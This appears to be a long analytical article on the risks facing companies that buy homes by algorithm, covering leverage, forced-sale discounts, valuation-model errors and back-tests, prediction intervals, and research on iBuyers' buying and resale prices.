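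However, *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2005) shows that ES needs a larger sample than VaR to reach the same accuracy. This is a serious problem for an iBuyer, because even 10,000 sales from last year all took place under the same market conditions and so provide roughly one observation of the shared error. A company that started after 2012 may have no data from a national fall in prices. Both ES and VaR also come from models that can be wrong, as JPMorgan's VaR model was before its 2012 trading loss.

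### Why borrowed money makes the tail matter more than the average

Suppose the company with 10,000 homes paid for them with $3.6 billion of borrowed money and $400 million of its own. A shared overestimate of 3% uses up 30% of its capital, and one of 10% uses up all of it.

The average error is then a poor guide to what errors cost. If the shared error is equally likely to be 3% too high or 3% too low, the company's capital ends the year at $280 million or $520 million, and over several years the gains and losses should roughly balance. If the error is 12% either way, the average is still zero, but the bad outcome is a loss of $480 million. A company that suffers this loss first goes bankrupt, so it can't make the later gains that would have offset it.

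Lenders can bring the trouble on sooner. *Credit Facilities, Long-Term Debt, and Convertible Notes*, in Opendoor's 2025 accounts, lists large revolving credit lines secured on its homes. These are "non-recourse", so the lender can generally claim only the homes, not the company's other assets. This caps the company's loss on each credit line at roughly what it put in, but a company that loses its credit can't buy many more homes. According to *Note 6. Credit Facilities and Other Debt*, the amount that Offerpad, a smaller iBuyer, may borrow against its homes can shrink as they pass set ages or their performance declines. Offerpad must then pledge more homes or repay part of the loan. At the end of 2025, one bank had made $200 million available to Offerpad but had committed to lend only $25 million of it.

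Loan terms that let lenders demand repayment after a set loss make losses jump. Suppose a company owns $4 billion of homes, and a loss of $200 million leads its lenders to demand repayment. The company can raise the cash only through a bulk sale, which costs another 4% of the homes' value, or $160 million. Overestimating the homes' value by 4.9% then costs $196 million, while overestimating it by 5% costs $360 million. The company therefore can't estimate the cost of one large error by adding up the costs of many small ones.

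### How a dealer should price when it holds too much

An iBuyer deals in homes much as a securities dealer deals in shares. Economists have studied for decades how such a dealer should set prices, and Biais, Glosten and Spatt, in *Market microstructure*, review the main models. In the approach of Ho and Stoll, the dealer dislikes risk. The midpoint between its buying and selling prices is

v − k × σ² × I

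where v is the expected value of the asset, k is the dealer's aversion to risk, σ² is the variance of the asset's value and I is the amount the dealer already holds. A dealer with a large stock should lower both prices, so that it buys less and sells more. If holding 5,000 homes justifies a cut of 1%, holding 10,000 justifies 2%. If the standard deviation of prices then doubles, the cut should be 8%.

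Amihud and Mendelson (1982), in *Asset Price Behavior in a Dealership Market*, model a dealer that is indifferent to risk but can hold only a limited inventory. They find that the dealer should steer towards a preferred inventory level. It lowers its buying and selling prices as its holdings rise, and the gap between them is smallest at the preferred level and widens on either side. An iBuyer with a fixed credit line is in much the same position.

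Biais and colleagues make the fair objection that it isn't obvious why a large institution should fear risks it can diversify away. They suggest that individual traders fear these risks because their pay depends on their profits. They also report that a dealer's inventory clearly affects its trades, but that the evidence for an effect on its quoted prices is weaker. The diversification objection applies less to an iBuyer, because owning more homes can't diversify away shared error.

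The harder problem is estimating σ², which the formula needs. An estimate from calm years will be too low, which makes the price cut too small. *Robust Market Making* (2025) describes work by Guéant on a dealer that knows it doesn't fully understand the market and adjusts its prices to carry less risk.

Houses also sell too slowly for the remedy to work as it does with shares. Buchak and colleagues found that iBuyers sold about half of their homes within three months and about three quarters within six. Cutting offers keeps the stock of homes from growing, but the company still has to hold or sell the ones it bought at last quarter's prices.

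### What a quick sale costs

The best-known estimates of forced-sale discounts come from Massachusetts. Campbell, Giglio and Pathak (2011), in *Forced Sales and House Prices*, matched the sellers in 1.8 million home sales between 1987 and early 2009 to records of deaths and bankruptcies. They compared forced sales with other sales in the same neighbourhood, allowing for the features of each home. Prices were 3–7% lower for homes sold around the time of a death or bankruptcy, and about 27% lower for homes sold after a foreclosure.

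The foreclosure discount probably overstates the discount an iBuyer would face. Foreclosed homes may suffer vandalism and neglect, and the discount was larger in cheap neighbourhoods, where the threat of damage is greater. The discount after a death seems to reflect poor upkeep by older owners rather than haste. The discount after a bankruptcy looks more like the effect of an urgent sale, and an iBuyer would be closer to that case because it repairs its homes.

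Other research similarly suggests that selling quickly lowers the price in normal times. Campbell and colleagues cite a study by Levitt and Syverson in which estate agents selling their own homes got about 4% more than their clients did, and took about 10% longer. They also cite Mayer's work on property auctions, which developers and banks use to sell quickly. Auctioned properties sold at a discount of up to 9% in Los Angeles during a boom, and 9% to 21% in Dallas during a bust.

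The Dallas figures matter most here, because a company tends to need a quick sale in a downturn. *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics* (Shleifer and Vishny, 2010) explains why the discount grows then. The buyers who would normally pay the most are often specialists in the same asset, and they are short of money for the same reason as the seller. The homes then go to buyers who value them less, and the low prices can set off further forced sales.

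It is less clear that selling many homes cheaply lowers the prices of the rest. Campbell and colleagues found that forced sales in a ZIP code did little to predict other prices there, and that when forced sales were at a wide discount, the gap usually closed because forced-sale prices recovered. Foreclosures did lower the prices of other homes within about a tenth of a mile, but damage and empty buildings may be the cause. A company selling repaired homes across a whole city might do little harm to the value of its remaining stock, but it should expect some harm if it sells forty homes on a single estate.

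### What waiting costs

A company that holds a home may get a better price later, but it has to pay the bills every month until it sells. An empty home also earns no rent, which Campbell and colleagues compare to throwing away the dividend on a share. In Buchak and colleagues' model, iBuyers' market share would nearly triple if they could easily rent out homes while they are for sale, which suggests how much the empty months cost. An absent owner is also slow to notice faults, so a small roof leak can do a lot of damage. These costs build up fastest on homes that are hard to sell. At Opendoor, 51% of homes had been on the market for more than 120 days in the third quarter of 2025, and 33% in the fourth.

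Falling prices also make homes slower to sell. Genesove and Mayer, in *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior* (2001), studied apartments in central Boston, where prices fell more than 40% in the four years after 1989. At the bottom of the market in 1992, fewer than 30% of listed apartments sold within 180 days. In 1997, after the recovery, more than 60% did.

Part of the reason was that owners who stood to lose money raised their asking prices by 25–35% of the gap between the purchase price and the apartment's current value. An owner who had paid $400,000 for an apartment now worth $360,000 would ask for roughly $10,000 to $14,000 more than an otherwise identical seller. The final price was higher by only 3–18% of the gap, or about $1,200 to $7,200 in this example, and the lower end of that range was not statistically significant. These owners also took longer to sell, because the chance of selling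 in any given week fell by 3–6% for every 10% of prospective loss.

Genesove and Mayer attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more keenly than a gain of the same size. A critic, in a comment also titled *Loss Aversion and Seller Behavior*, accepts the pattern but argues that loss aversion can't explain it. Investors, who treat a home as a business asset, still showed about half the effect that owner-occupiers did. Managers who have to report a write-down have their own reasons to hold out for the price their company paid, even though that price doesn't affect what the home will sell for.

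### Hold or sell: a worked decision

Suppose a company paid 100 for a home that is now worth 96 in an ordinary sale. An investor will buy it today for 92 as part of a bulk purchase. Finding an ordinary buyer will take four months and cost 2.8, assuming interest, tax, insurance and upkeep total 0.7 a month. The original price of 100 is irrelevant to whether the company should sell now or wait.

If prices stay flat, waiting brings in 96 − 2.8 = 93.2, which beats 92. If they change by a fraction g each month, waiting wins when

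96 × (1 + g)⁴ − 2.8 > 92

which means that g must be greater than about −0.3%.

| Monthly change in prices | Proceeds from waiting, after costs | Compared with selling at 92 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5% | 95.1 | +3.1 |
| 0% | 93.2 | +1.2 |
| −0.3% | 92.1 | +0.1 |
| −1% | 89.4 | −2.6 |
| −2% | 85.7 | −6.3 |

The decision therefore depends on whether prices will fall by more than about 1.2% over four months. The company has to forecast the market to make it, and it is probably in this position because its last forecast was wrong. If it bought 10,000 homes at $400,000 each and holds them all, one point in the table is worth $40 million. Waiting gains $48 million if prices are flat and loses about $103 million if they fall by 1% a month.

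Errors in the other inputs can also change the decision. The 92 is a real bid, but the 96 is the model's estimate. If the home is really worth 94, waiting brings in 91.2 in a flat market, and the company should sell now. If the home is worth 96 but takes six months to sell instead of four, costs rise to 4.2 and waiting brings in 91.8, slightly less than the bid, even with flat prices.

Waiting is more attractive because the company doesn't have to commit to all four months. Suppose prices are equally likely to rise or fall by 1% a month, and the company learns which after one month. If it always waits the full four months, it gets 97.1 in the rising market and 89.4 in the falling one, an average of 93.3. If it can still sell in bulk after the first month at the same percentage discount, it gets 90.4 in the falling market, which raises the average by about half a point to 93.7.

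That option depends on bulk buyers still being there. If, once prices start to fall, the discount widens to 9%, the bottom of Mayer's range for Dallas, a bulk sale after one month brings in only 85.8. That is worse than carrying on, so the option is worth nothing. A company that doubts its own forecast has a reason to sell some homes early, while other buyers still have money. Zillow and Opendoor later faced versions of this choice. Zillow sold thousands of homes in bulk as it closed its business, while Opendoor mostly worked through its stock.

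## Back-tests: how large valuation errors are and where they occur

The calculations so far have assumed errors of 3% or 6%. Analysts measure a model's real errors with a back-test, which compares the sale prices of homes with the values the model gave them on an earlier date. The measured error can change by a factor of two or three depending on the date of the estimate, and it also depends on which homes are in the sample and how the analyst treats extreme cases.

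### What makes a model look better than it is

A home's asking price is a strong clue to its sale price. In 2017 Redfin, a property broker that publishes its own home estimates, released a test on more than 5,000 sales of homes that were already on the market. Redfin's median error was 2.06%, and Zillow's was 5.95%. Zillow's reply, *Home Value Estimates*, compared estimates from before and after each listing for homes in King County, Washington.

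| Median error, King County | Zillow | Redfin | Asking price alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before listing (359 homes) | 7.8% | 9.1% | – |
| After listing (404 homes) | 4.1% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

Zillow's model was more accurate before homes were listed and Redfin's was more accurate afterwards, when the asking price alone predicted the sale price better than Zillow's estimate did. According to Zillow, Redfin based its estimates for listed homes directly on the asking price. Zillow gave the example of a home in Irmo, South Carolina, that appeared online at $129,900,000 instead of $129,900. Redfin's estimate was more than $130 million and Zillow's was around $120,000. The home sold for $130,000.

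Zillow's model now includes the asking price too, and its median error for listed homes is 1.83%, close to the 1.96% Redfin reports for its own model.

Information from the future can also get into a test through the model itself. Zillow publishes a chart of each home's past estimates and says that a past estimate never uses later sales. But Fu, Jin and Liu (2022), in *Does Human-Algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, point out that the chart comes from running the newest algorithm on old data, so it can differ a lot from what people saw at the time. A back-test on those figures measures how today's model would have done, which is usually better than the old one did. Academic tests often split sales at random into training and test sets, so the model learns partly from sales that took place after the ones it has to predict.

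A back-test also covers only homes that sold and had an estimate. Zillow withholds an estimate when the model finds it too uncertain or when an area has few recent sales, and Fu and colleagues found that Zillow was more likely to remove an estimate that was far from the asking price. The average error therefore leaves out some of the worst cases. The usual check is the hit rate, the share of homes for which the model gives an estimate. In King County, Zillow's was 100% before listing and Redfin's was 95%.

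Extreme valuation errors are harder to deal with because some of them come from mistakes in the sale records. *Hidden Errors in Big Data* (2026) compared prices from Cotality, a company that sells property data, with the true prices of single-family homes sold in Philadelphia from 2019 to 2021. Only 0.5% to 0.6% of Cotality's prices were wrong by more than 5%, but the average error among those ranged from $119,000 to $707,000. Analysts have good reason to drop such cases, but the same filter also removes homes that the model overvalued by 200%, because they look much the same in the data as typing mistakes.

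### The Zestimate's published accuracy

Zillow's *What is a Zestimate?* lists a median error of 7.01% for unlisted homes in its July 2025 tables, little changed from 6.9% in March 2022. The median error ranges from 4.54% in Nevada to 11.37% in the Pittsburgh area and 12.03% in Vermont. At $371,000, the average price of the homes Opendoor sold in 2025, half of the errors would exceed about $17,000 in Nevada and $45,000 in Vermont. Nevada has many similar, fairly new homes and Vermont has few sales, which probably explains much of the gap.

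In the King County test, many errors were much larger than the median. Before listing, 38% of Zillow's estimates missed the sale price by more than 10%, and 11% missed by more than 20%. For Redfin, the shares were 47% and 20%.

About 11% of Zillow estimates miss by more than 20%. On 1,000 homes worth $371,000 each, 110 estimates would be off by at least $74,000, about six times what Opendoor earned on an average home in 2025 before interest and overheads. If half of the 110 were too high, a company that paid those prices would overpay by at least $4.1 million, or about a third of what it would earn on all 1,000 homes at Opendoor's average. The true figure would be larger, because an estimate that is 80% too high counts the same in the 11% as one that is 21% too high.

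Large errors are also more common than a bell curve would predict. Under a bell curve with a median error of 7.8%, about 8% of Zillow's estimates would miss by more than 20%, but the actual share was 11%. Redfin's actual share was 20%, compared with 14% under a bell curve. In a sample of only 359 homes, chance could explain Zillow's gap but not Redfin's.

### Where the largest errors are

The most detailed recent evidence comes from Cook County, where the assessor revalues a third of the county each year. *Fairness Drift* compares assessed values with 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022, and follows the reassessments after that. The table shows the average size of the error just after each area's first valuation under the new boosted-tree model, with neighbourhoods grouped by their typical price in 2016 and 2017.

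| Neighbourhoods | Chicago, 2021 | Northern suburbs, 2022 | Southern suburbs, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest fifth | 43.9% | 16.8% | 41.7% |
| Second fifth | 36.2% | 14.7% | 26.2% |
| Middle fifth | 23.2% | 15.6% | 21.0% |
| Fourth fifth | 19.2% | 15.5% | 17.4% |
| Most expensive fifth | 15.5% | 18.0% | 17.5% |

These are averages, so they are not comparable with Zillow's medians. The model was far less accurate in the cheap neighbourhoods of Chicago and the southern suburbs than anywhere else. One likely reason is hidden changes in condition. In the cheapest neighbourhoods, 40% to 50% of repeat sales involved homes renovated for a quick resale, and the work may be missing from the public records a model uses. *Fairness Drift* also cites research that found Zillow's estimates least accurate in low-income neighbourhoods.

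Dollar errors can still be larger in expensive neighbourhoods. A 44% error on a $100,000 home is $44,000, while a 15.5% error on a $600,000 home is $93,000. A company that buys in cheap areas therefore risks fewer dollars on each home but a larger share of the money it invests.

One problem in fast-moving markets is that valuations go out of date. In the northern suburbs, the assessor's old values, set in 2019 and cut during the pandemic, differed from 2022 sale prices by an average of 30.5%, compared with 15.9% for the new values.

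Even an updated model can carry a price trend forward after it has ended. Between 2017 and 2022, prices nearly doubled in the cheapest fifth of neighbourhoods in the southern suburbs, but the rise stalled in 2023. The new values for 2023 were too high in the places where prices had risen fastest. For every 10 percentage points of extra annual growth, a neighbourhood's values were about 3.4% higher relative to sale prices. In Chicago in 2021, where the rise continued, the same algorithm produced values about 8% lower relative to sale prices for the same extra growth. In both cases, homes in the same neighbourhood tended to be misvalued in the same direction.

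The choice of algorithm seems to matter less than the turn in the market. In the 2023 test on 1,751 sales, the simple regression had an average error of 25.9%, slightly lower than the boosted-tree model's 26.6%.

*Fairness Drift* mostly studies averages rather than tail errors. It caps extreme errors and leaves out sales below $10,000 and the most expensive 0.5% of sales. Even so, the largest error left in its main sample was 728%.

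Bad input data causes some large errors. *The Architecture of Trust* (2025) lists overstated floor areas, wrong room counts and unrecorded renovations among the common faults in US property data. It puts the median error of modern AVMs below 5%, but only in markets with many recent sales.

Text and photographs could supply some of the missing facts. *On the Performance of LLMs for Real Estate Appraisal* (2025) describes how large language models extract information from property descriptions, market reports and reviews. But the best description of a home is usually the listing, which doesn't exist yet when an iBuyer bids. The company has to rely on photographs from the owner, who has a reason to leave out the rooms in the worst condition.

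*Deep Learning for Art Market Valuation* (2025) uses images and other data to try to predict the errors in auction houses' estimates. Most of the errors were close to zero, but the distribution had fat tails and was wider for works that had not been to auction before. The model could predict little of the error. The study reports average errors separately for works with and without an earlier sale, but most housing studies don't do the same for homes that rarely trade. Art is harder to value than housing, but expert auction specialists can examine the work closely and still make large errors, so inspections probably won't remove the tail errors on unusual homes either.

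### Whether an estimate can move the price it predicts

A back-test measures a model's error against the sale price, which isn't fully independent of the estimate if the buyer and seller saw the estimate first. An estimate that is too high could then raise the sale price, and the model could use that sale as a comparable and overvalue other homes.

Fu and colleagues tested this by collecting the Zillow pages of about 800,000 homes in Austin, Boston and Pittsburgh roughly every two weeks from March 2019 to March 2021. Their main sample has 38,491 homes that went on the market. A home's quality raises both its estimate and its price, so a correlation between the two would not show that estimates affect prices. They therefore used three dates in 2019 when Zillow changed its algorithm and estimates jumped although the homes had not changed.

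A 1% higher estimate before listing led sellers to ask 0.73% more, or 0.58% more when the sample included only listings within about a month of an algorithm change. Buyers responded much less. With the asking price held constant, a 1% higher estimate raised the sale price by 0.08%. That result rests on 1,059 sales and is not statistically significant when the June update, which left no trace in Zillow's charts of past estimates, is excluded. Zillow's estimates then moved towards the asking price after a listing and towards the sale price after a sale, so estimates and prices influenced each other.

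Fu and colleagues simulated 10,000 similar homes and raised all the estimates by an average of 20% to test how errors spread. Prices jumped, then returned to normal after about 60 weekly steps. The error faded because only part of it carried over from each step to the next. Errors on single homes hardly spread, since the estimate for any one home is an average over many others. Sixty weeks is a long time for a company that hopes to resell in a few months, but a 20% shock is unrealistically large.

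Fu and colleagues used the pandemic as a real-world test. Some homes had been listed but not yet sold when the US president declared a national emergency on 13 March 2020. They measured whether those homes sold for unexpectedly high or low prices relative to their asking prices, and sorted ZIP codes by whether the shock was positive or negative. They then compared homes listed later.

In May and June, sale prices were 4.7% higher in the ZIP codes with a positive shock. The gap shrank to 2.7% in July and August and 1.7% in September and October, and was slightly negative by the end of the year. The gap in asking prices lasted through August and then lost statistical significance. This is good evidence that the effect on prices faded within months, but there is weaker evidence that the effect on estimates faded. The gap in pre-listing estimates was still 4.0% in November and December, close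 to its summer level, and was statistically insignificant partly because the measurement is noisy.

The study covers three cities and two years, and doesn't consider whether the estimate affects an owner's decision to sell. Its results suggest that feedback in those cities moves prices slightly towards the estimate, which makes published accuracy look slightly better than it is, but doesn't create lasting bubbles.

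### Confidence scores and prediction intervals

A single figure doesn't show how reliable it is. Some AVMs add a confidence score for each estimate, and others give a prediction interval, a range that should contain the sale price a stated share of the time, such as 90%. A score of 85 means little until someone has checked how often estimates with that score are far from the sale price. Intervals are easier to check, because the stated share can be compared with the share of sale prices that fell inside them.

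Conformal prediction builds intervals that contain the actual outcome as often as stated, without assuming that errors follow a bell curve. The simplest version has five steps.

1. Divide past sales at random into a training set and a calibration set.
2. Train the model on the training set only.
3. For each home in the calibration set, calculate the size of the model's error as a percentage of its estimate.
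4. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and find the cutoff for 90%. With 999 homes, it is the 900th error.
5. Put a range of that size around each new estimate. If the 900th error is 16%, a home with an estimate of $400,000 gets a range of $336,000 to $464,000.

This works because, if the new home comes from the same pool as the other 999, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 1,000 errors are ranked by size. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 900. The reasoning holds for any model, good or bad, but a bad model produces wider ranges.

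*Uncertainty quantification in automated valuation models with spatially weighted conformal prediction* uses conformal prediction to put price ranges around a model's estimates for 26,362 apartments sold in Oslo in 2016 and 2017. The data came from a Norwegian valuation company that employs the lead author. The model's estimates were within 10% of the sale price for 71.0% of the apartments and within 20% for 93.8%. The ranges from every version of the method contained close to 90% of sale prices, and the narrowest had a typical width of about 32% of the price, or 16% either way. An iBuyer's combined fee and spread of 9% would be well below that 16%.

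The 90% guarantee is an average over all homes, so coverage can be poor for some of them. Suppose a company values 10,000 homes, of which 1,000 are unusual. Its ranges contain the sale price for 92% of the 9,000 common homes and 72% of the unusual ones. That makes 8,280 + 720 = 9,000 homes, or exactly 90%. But if half of the homes the company buys are unusual, its ranges contain the sale price for only 82% of its purchases.

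The usual remedy is to calibrate each group of homes separately, so that unusual homes get a wider range based on their own past errors. *Mondrian* conformal prediction does this, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that it gives at least the stated coverage within every group. A 90% range requires at least nine past sales in the group, and with only nine, the largest error among them sets the width of the range. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual home unless the ranges are infinitely wide.

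In Oslo, calibrating by city district evened out coverage between districts. Giving more weight to nearby sales, with the weight falling by half over 800 metres, worked better on a finer grid of the city. Both methods help with differences between places, but not with changes over time. The Oslo test mixed sales from both years at random, so it doesn't measure the effect of a turn in prices. If prices change direction, recent homes no longer come from the same distribution as the calibration homes, and the 90% coverage guarantee doesn't apply.

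### The homes that owners agree to sell

Choosing homes after making the estimates also breaks the guarantee. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) gives an example in which an analyst keeps only the homes with high predicted prices and builds a 90% range for each one. Ordinary conformal ranges then miss the actual price far more than 10% of the time. The analyst can correct for this because they know the rule that selected the homes.

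An iBuyer doesn't know the selection rule, because the owners decide whether to sell. In the earlier derivation, with errors of 6%, a 5% discount and a 3% saving for the owner, owners accept only when the model overvalues their home by more than 2%, so 37% of them accept. The model's 90% range is about 10% either way, so it overvalues 5% of all homes by more than that, and all of their owners accept. These homes therefore make up 5/37, or about 14%, of the company's purchases, nearly three times their share in the back-test.

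Sale records contain the price each home fetched on the open market, but not how its owner would have replied to the company's offer. A back-test based on these records therefore wouldn't show which owners would have accepted, even if it were larger, excluded asking prices, reported its hit rate accurately and included every extreme error.

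## Sales records: where companies that buy homes by algorithm make and lose money

US counties record the buyer, seller and date of each home sale and, in most states, the price. Researchers can therefore follow a home from its owner's sale to an iBuyer through its resale and compare both prices with those of similar homes nearby.

Buchak and colleagues studied sales records from 2013 to 2018 in five markets where iBuyers were active: Phoenix, Las Vegas, Dallas, Orlando and Gwinnett County, near Atlanta. The records contain about 5,900 purchases and 7,400 resales by iBuyers, and about 885,000 other sales. The researchers had to identify the companies by name, because Opendoor, for example, bought homes through entities such as OD Arizona D LLC. In Phoenix, iBuyers' share of sales rose from about 1% in 2015 to 6% in 2018. That year it was about 4% in Las Vegas and Gwinnett County and 2% in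 Dallas and Orlando.

### The gap between buying and selling prices

On average, iBuyers resold homes for about 5% more than they paid. To find out where this gross spread came from, Buchak and colleagues fitted a hedonic regression with one extra term:

log(price) = b × (1 if an iBuyer bought the home, otherwise 0) + home features + price level for that ZIP code and quarter + error

The coefficient b was −3.6%, meaning that iBuyers paid 3.6% less than other buyers did for similar homes in the same ZIP code and quarter, or about $9,000 less on an average home. When the regression instead used a term for homes that an iBuyer sold, those homes sold for 1.6% more than similar homes, or about $4,000. Most of the spread therefore came from buying at a discount.

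The discount could also mean that iBuyers bought worse homes, with faults missing from the records. But hidden faults such as noisy neighbours would still be there three months later and should have lowered the resale price too, yet iBuyers sold at a premium. This argument is weaker if the companies improved the homes before reselling them. Buchak and colleagues think they did little, because 2% of iBuyers' listings mentioned renovation, compared with 29% of listings by "flippers", absentee owners who relist a home within a year. Listings are a poor measure of improvements, since new paint and carpet can raise a price without counting as a renovation, and Opendoor reports that contractors repair its homes before resale.

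The spread has to cover an iBuyer's costs before any of it becomes profit. During these years iBuyers charged sellers a fee of 6.5–7.5% and, according to slides that Buchak and colleagues presented in 2021, paid agents about 6% when they resold. The fee therefore added only about one point to the spread, leaving roughly 6% of the price for repairs, interest, tax, upkeep and staff. Piskorski, one of the co-authors, writes in a Columbia Business School article that Opendoor and Zillow have persistently lost money, generally 5–15% of revenue, although Zillow's figure includes its other businesses.

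The companies' gains had fallen below this average by 2018, when the purchase discount was 2.7% and the resale premium 0.5%, a total of only 3.2%. Inman's *Do iBuyers make fair market offers* (2019) reports a similar median gain of 3.3% on homes that Opendoor and Zillow bought and resold in 2019. Subtracting 0.9% for the general rise in prices over a typical 90 days leaves 2.4%, before the cost of any improvements. The companies were earning less on each home as they grew, possibly because of competition between them.

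Collateral Analytics, a valuation firm, produced a much larger estimate of what sellers give up. It compared about 6,000 iBuyer purchases in Phoenix, Atlanta, Charlotte and Las Vegas with values from its own AVM. According to Inman's *IBuyers Cost Sellers Up To 15% Of A Home's Value, Study Finds* (2019), selling to an iBuyer could cost as much as 15% of a home's value. That figure is the top of a range, and an AVM can't detect a worn-out roof, which an iBuyer's inspector would deduct for. The comparison by Buchak and colleagues is more reliable because they could check the purchase price against the resale price.

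### What the average spread leaves out

The spread averaged 4.9% across homes, with a standard deviation of 6.4%. If spreads followed a bell curve, iBuyers would have resold about 22% of their homes for less than they paid, before costs.

These figures exclude the largest errors. Buchak and colleagues dropped every home whose return was above 50% or below −50%, either in total or annualized. For a home held for three months, the annual rule removes any loss of more than about 16% and any gain of more than about 11%. The rule is reasonable for studying typical returns, because a mistyped price can produce an absurd annual rate. But it would also remove the 36% losses that Model B caused in the theory section, so we can't tell from these records how much the companies lost to tail errors.

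The returns also cover only homes that had already sold. At the end of 2018, iBuyers still held about 1,500 homes, a quarter of their recorded purchases. Many had been bought recently, but hard-to-sell homes were probably overrepresented among them.

An iBuyer's errors on different homes may be related. Buchak and colleagues grouped the homes that each buyer bought in each quarter, an average of 113 per group for iBuyers. Annualized returns on single homes had a standard deviation of 19.7%. If the returns in a group were unrelated, averaging 113 of them would cut this to about 1.9%, but the standard deviation across groups was 8.7%. Differences between companies and some small groups explain part of the excess. The rest is what one would expect if homes that a company buys at the same time do well or badly together, even when prices are mostly rising, as they were in this period.

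### Which homes the companies avoided

To measure how hard a home was to price, Buchak and colleagues fitted a hedonic regression to sales from 2006 to 2012, before iBuyers entered the market. They then used a second regression to predict the size of the first one's errors from a home's features. The errors tended to be largest for old homes and homes on large lots.

iBuyers bought none of the homes in the hardest quarter to price, even in markets where they were active. In 2018, when they bought about 5% of homes, a predicted error 10 points higher lowered a home's chance of going to an iBuyer by about 0.8 points. They also avoided homes that were likely to sell slowly, and bought none with less than a 20% chance of selling within three months. Seiler and Yang (2023), in *The burgeoning role of iBuyers in the housing market*, likewise found that iBuyers tend to enter neighbourhoods with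 similar, easily priced homes. They also agree that the purchase discount reflects what motivated sellers will pay for convenience, not worse homes.

iBuyers earned their lowest returns on the harder homes among those they did buy. Other owners who resold within two years earned higher annualized returns on hard-to-price homes, while iBuyers earned slightly lower ones and took longer to sell them. This is the best evidence of adverse selection in the records. If the pricing errors had been random, they would have made returns more variable but left the average unchanged. A turn in the market is a less likely explanation, because Buchak and colleagues compared homes bought in the same ZIP code and quarter. It remains possible, since the owners may have resold those homes at different times. They acknowledge another possible cause, which is that iBuyers may have cut prices on slow-selling homes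 to avoid the cost of keeping them empty.

Owners who sold to iBuyers don't seem to have been offloading homes they had already failed to sell. Only 0.4% of iBuyers' purchases followed a failed listing in the previous year, compared with 2% of other purchases.

Buchak and colleagues also infer that iBuyers price homes by formula, because recorded features, ZIP code and quarter explained 83% of the variation in the prices iBuyers paid and 68% in sales without an iBuyer. They conclude that ordinary buyers use information that iBuyers lack, such as the view or the state of the house next door. But the same factors explained 80% of the variation when iBuyers resold homes to ordinary buyers, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the kind of home iBuyers choose. The gap is also smaller without the ZIP code and quarter terms, which can fit a small sample closely by chance. Recorded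 features alone explained 48% of the variation in the prices iBuyers paid and 40% in sales without an iBuyer.

Because the companies chose which homes to buy, the records can't show what would have happened if they had bought the hardest quarter of homes. Buchak and colleagues built a model of the housing market to address such questions.

### A model of the market

The model works as follows.

1. A household lives in a home that suits it. About every six and a half years, on average, something changes and it wants to move. Half of these households are impatient.
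2. A household can own only one home at a time, so it must sell before it buys. It can list the home, which takes about 90 days to sell, or accept an iBuyer's offer, which closes in 15 days.
3. About 11% of homes have a hidden fault. The owner knows about it, but the iBuyer sees only a signal of "good" or "bad" that is sometimes wrong, and bases its offer on the signal.
4. The iBuyer lists the home and waits for a buyer. The home stands empty in the meantime, and its upkeep costs may jump.

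In the model, each household and iBuyer makes its best choice given what the others do. Buchak and colleagues calibrated the model by choosing values for eleven unknown quantities that brought it as close as possible to twelve figures from the 2018 data. The model matches some of these figures much better than others.

| Figure for 2018 | Records | Model |
|---|---|---|
| iBuyers' share of sales | 4.88% | 4.88% |
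| iBuyers' discount when buying | 2.67% | 2.90% |
| iBuyers' premium when selling | 0.50% | −0.01% |
| Days an iBuyer's home takes to sell | 97 | 97 |
| Gap in asking price between patient and impatient sellers | 3.50% | 0.14% |
| Share of iBuyers' homes that need repair | 5.9% | 11.3% |

The large miss on asking prices matters because impatient sellers provide almost all of the iBuyers' business in the model. About 10% of them sell to an iBuyer, compared with 0.07% of patient sellers. Independent evidence gives this some support. After iBuyers arrived, owner-occupiers who sold the kind of home iBuyers buy became 0.8 percentage points more likely to leave the local market, from a base of 21%.

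### Changing the model's assumptions

Buchak and colleagues then changed one or two features of the model at a time and recalculated the iBuyers' share of sales.

| Change | iBuyers' share of sales |
|---|---|
| None | 4.9% |
| Closing takes 90 days instead of 15 | About 0% |
| Closing takes 25 days | Below 1% |
| The signal is wrong a quarter of the time | Below 2% |
| The signal is no better than a coin toss | Just above 1% |
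| The iBuyer rents the home out during the sale | About 14% |
| Ordinary homes sell in about 30 days | Close to 0% |
| Perfect technology | At most 20% |

A dealer that values homes perfectly but takes three months to close has almost no market, because impatient sellers might as well list their homes. A fast dealer that can't tell good homes from bad has to lower its offers, which sets off the spiral that Akerlof described.

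These results are limited evidence about valuation errors. In the calibrated model, a hidden fault costs $1,490, about 0.6% of a typical home's price, and the signal is wrong 0.3% of the time. By comparison, a hedonic regression on real sales had an average error of 14.3%. Buchak and colleagues interpret the low estimates as a sign that iBuyers detect the most serious faults or protect themselves through the contract. The model therefore shows that small errors can matter when margins are thin, but it includes no homes that the iBuyer overvalues by 40% and no year in which all the estimates are too high. The 20% ceiling must also come mostly from something other than better valuation, since the iBuyer in the model already values homes almost perfectly.

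The rental result is the least certain. It implies that empty homes are very costly to iBuyers, but the same paper's conclusion calls this cost "not quantitatively important", and the 2021 slides also describe it as small.

The 5% valuation error at which the iBuyers' share collapses comes from a later version of the paper, which the Journal of Political Economy has accepted. In it, Buchak and colleagues study durable goods more generally, varying how much the seller knows that the dealer doesn't, how quickly the goods sell, and how much buyers' tastes differ. They suggest that dealers are more common for cars than for homes because cars are more alike, are easier to price, and can be moved to where the buyers are.

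### Testing the model against local prices

Buchak and colleagues also tested the model on data they had not used to calibrate it. In the model, iBuyers' arrival raises house prices by 0.8%, because homes that are easier to sell are worth more. In the sales records, each additional percentage point of iBuyer market share was associated with a price rise of about 1.4% on homes iBuyers did not buy.

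The paper treats this as a close match, but it miscalculates 0.8% divided by the iBuyers' 4.88% share as 1.6 instead of 0.16. The effect in the records is therefore nearly nine times as large as the one in the model. The model also predicts a 0.14% increase in quick sales, while the records show 1.57%. It gets the direction of both effects right but greatly underestimates their size.

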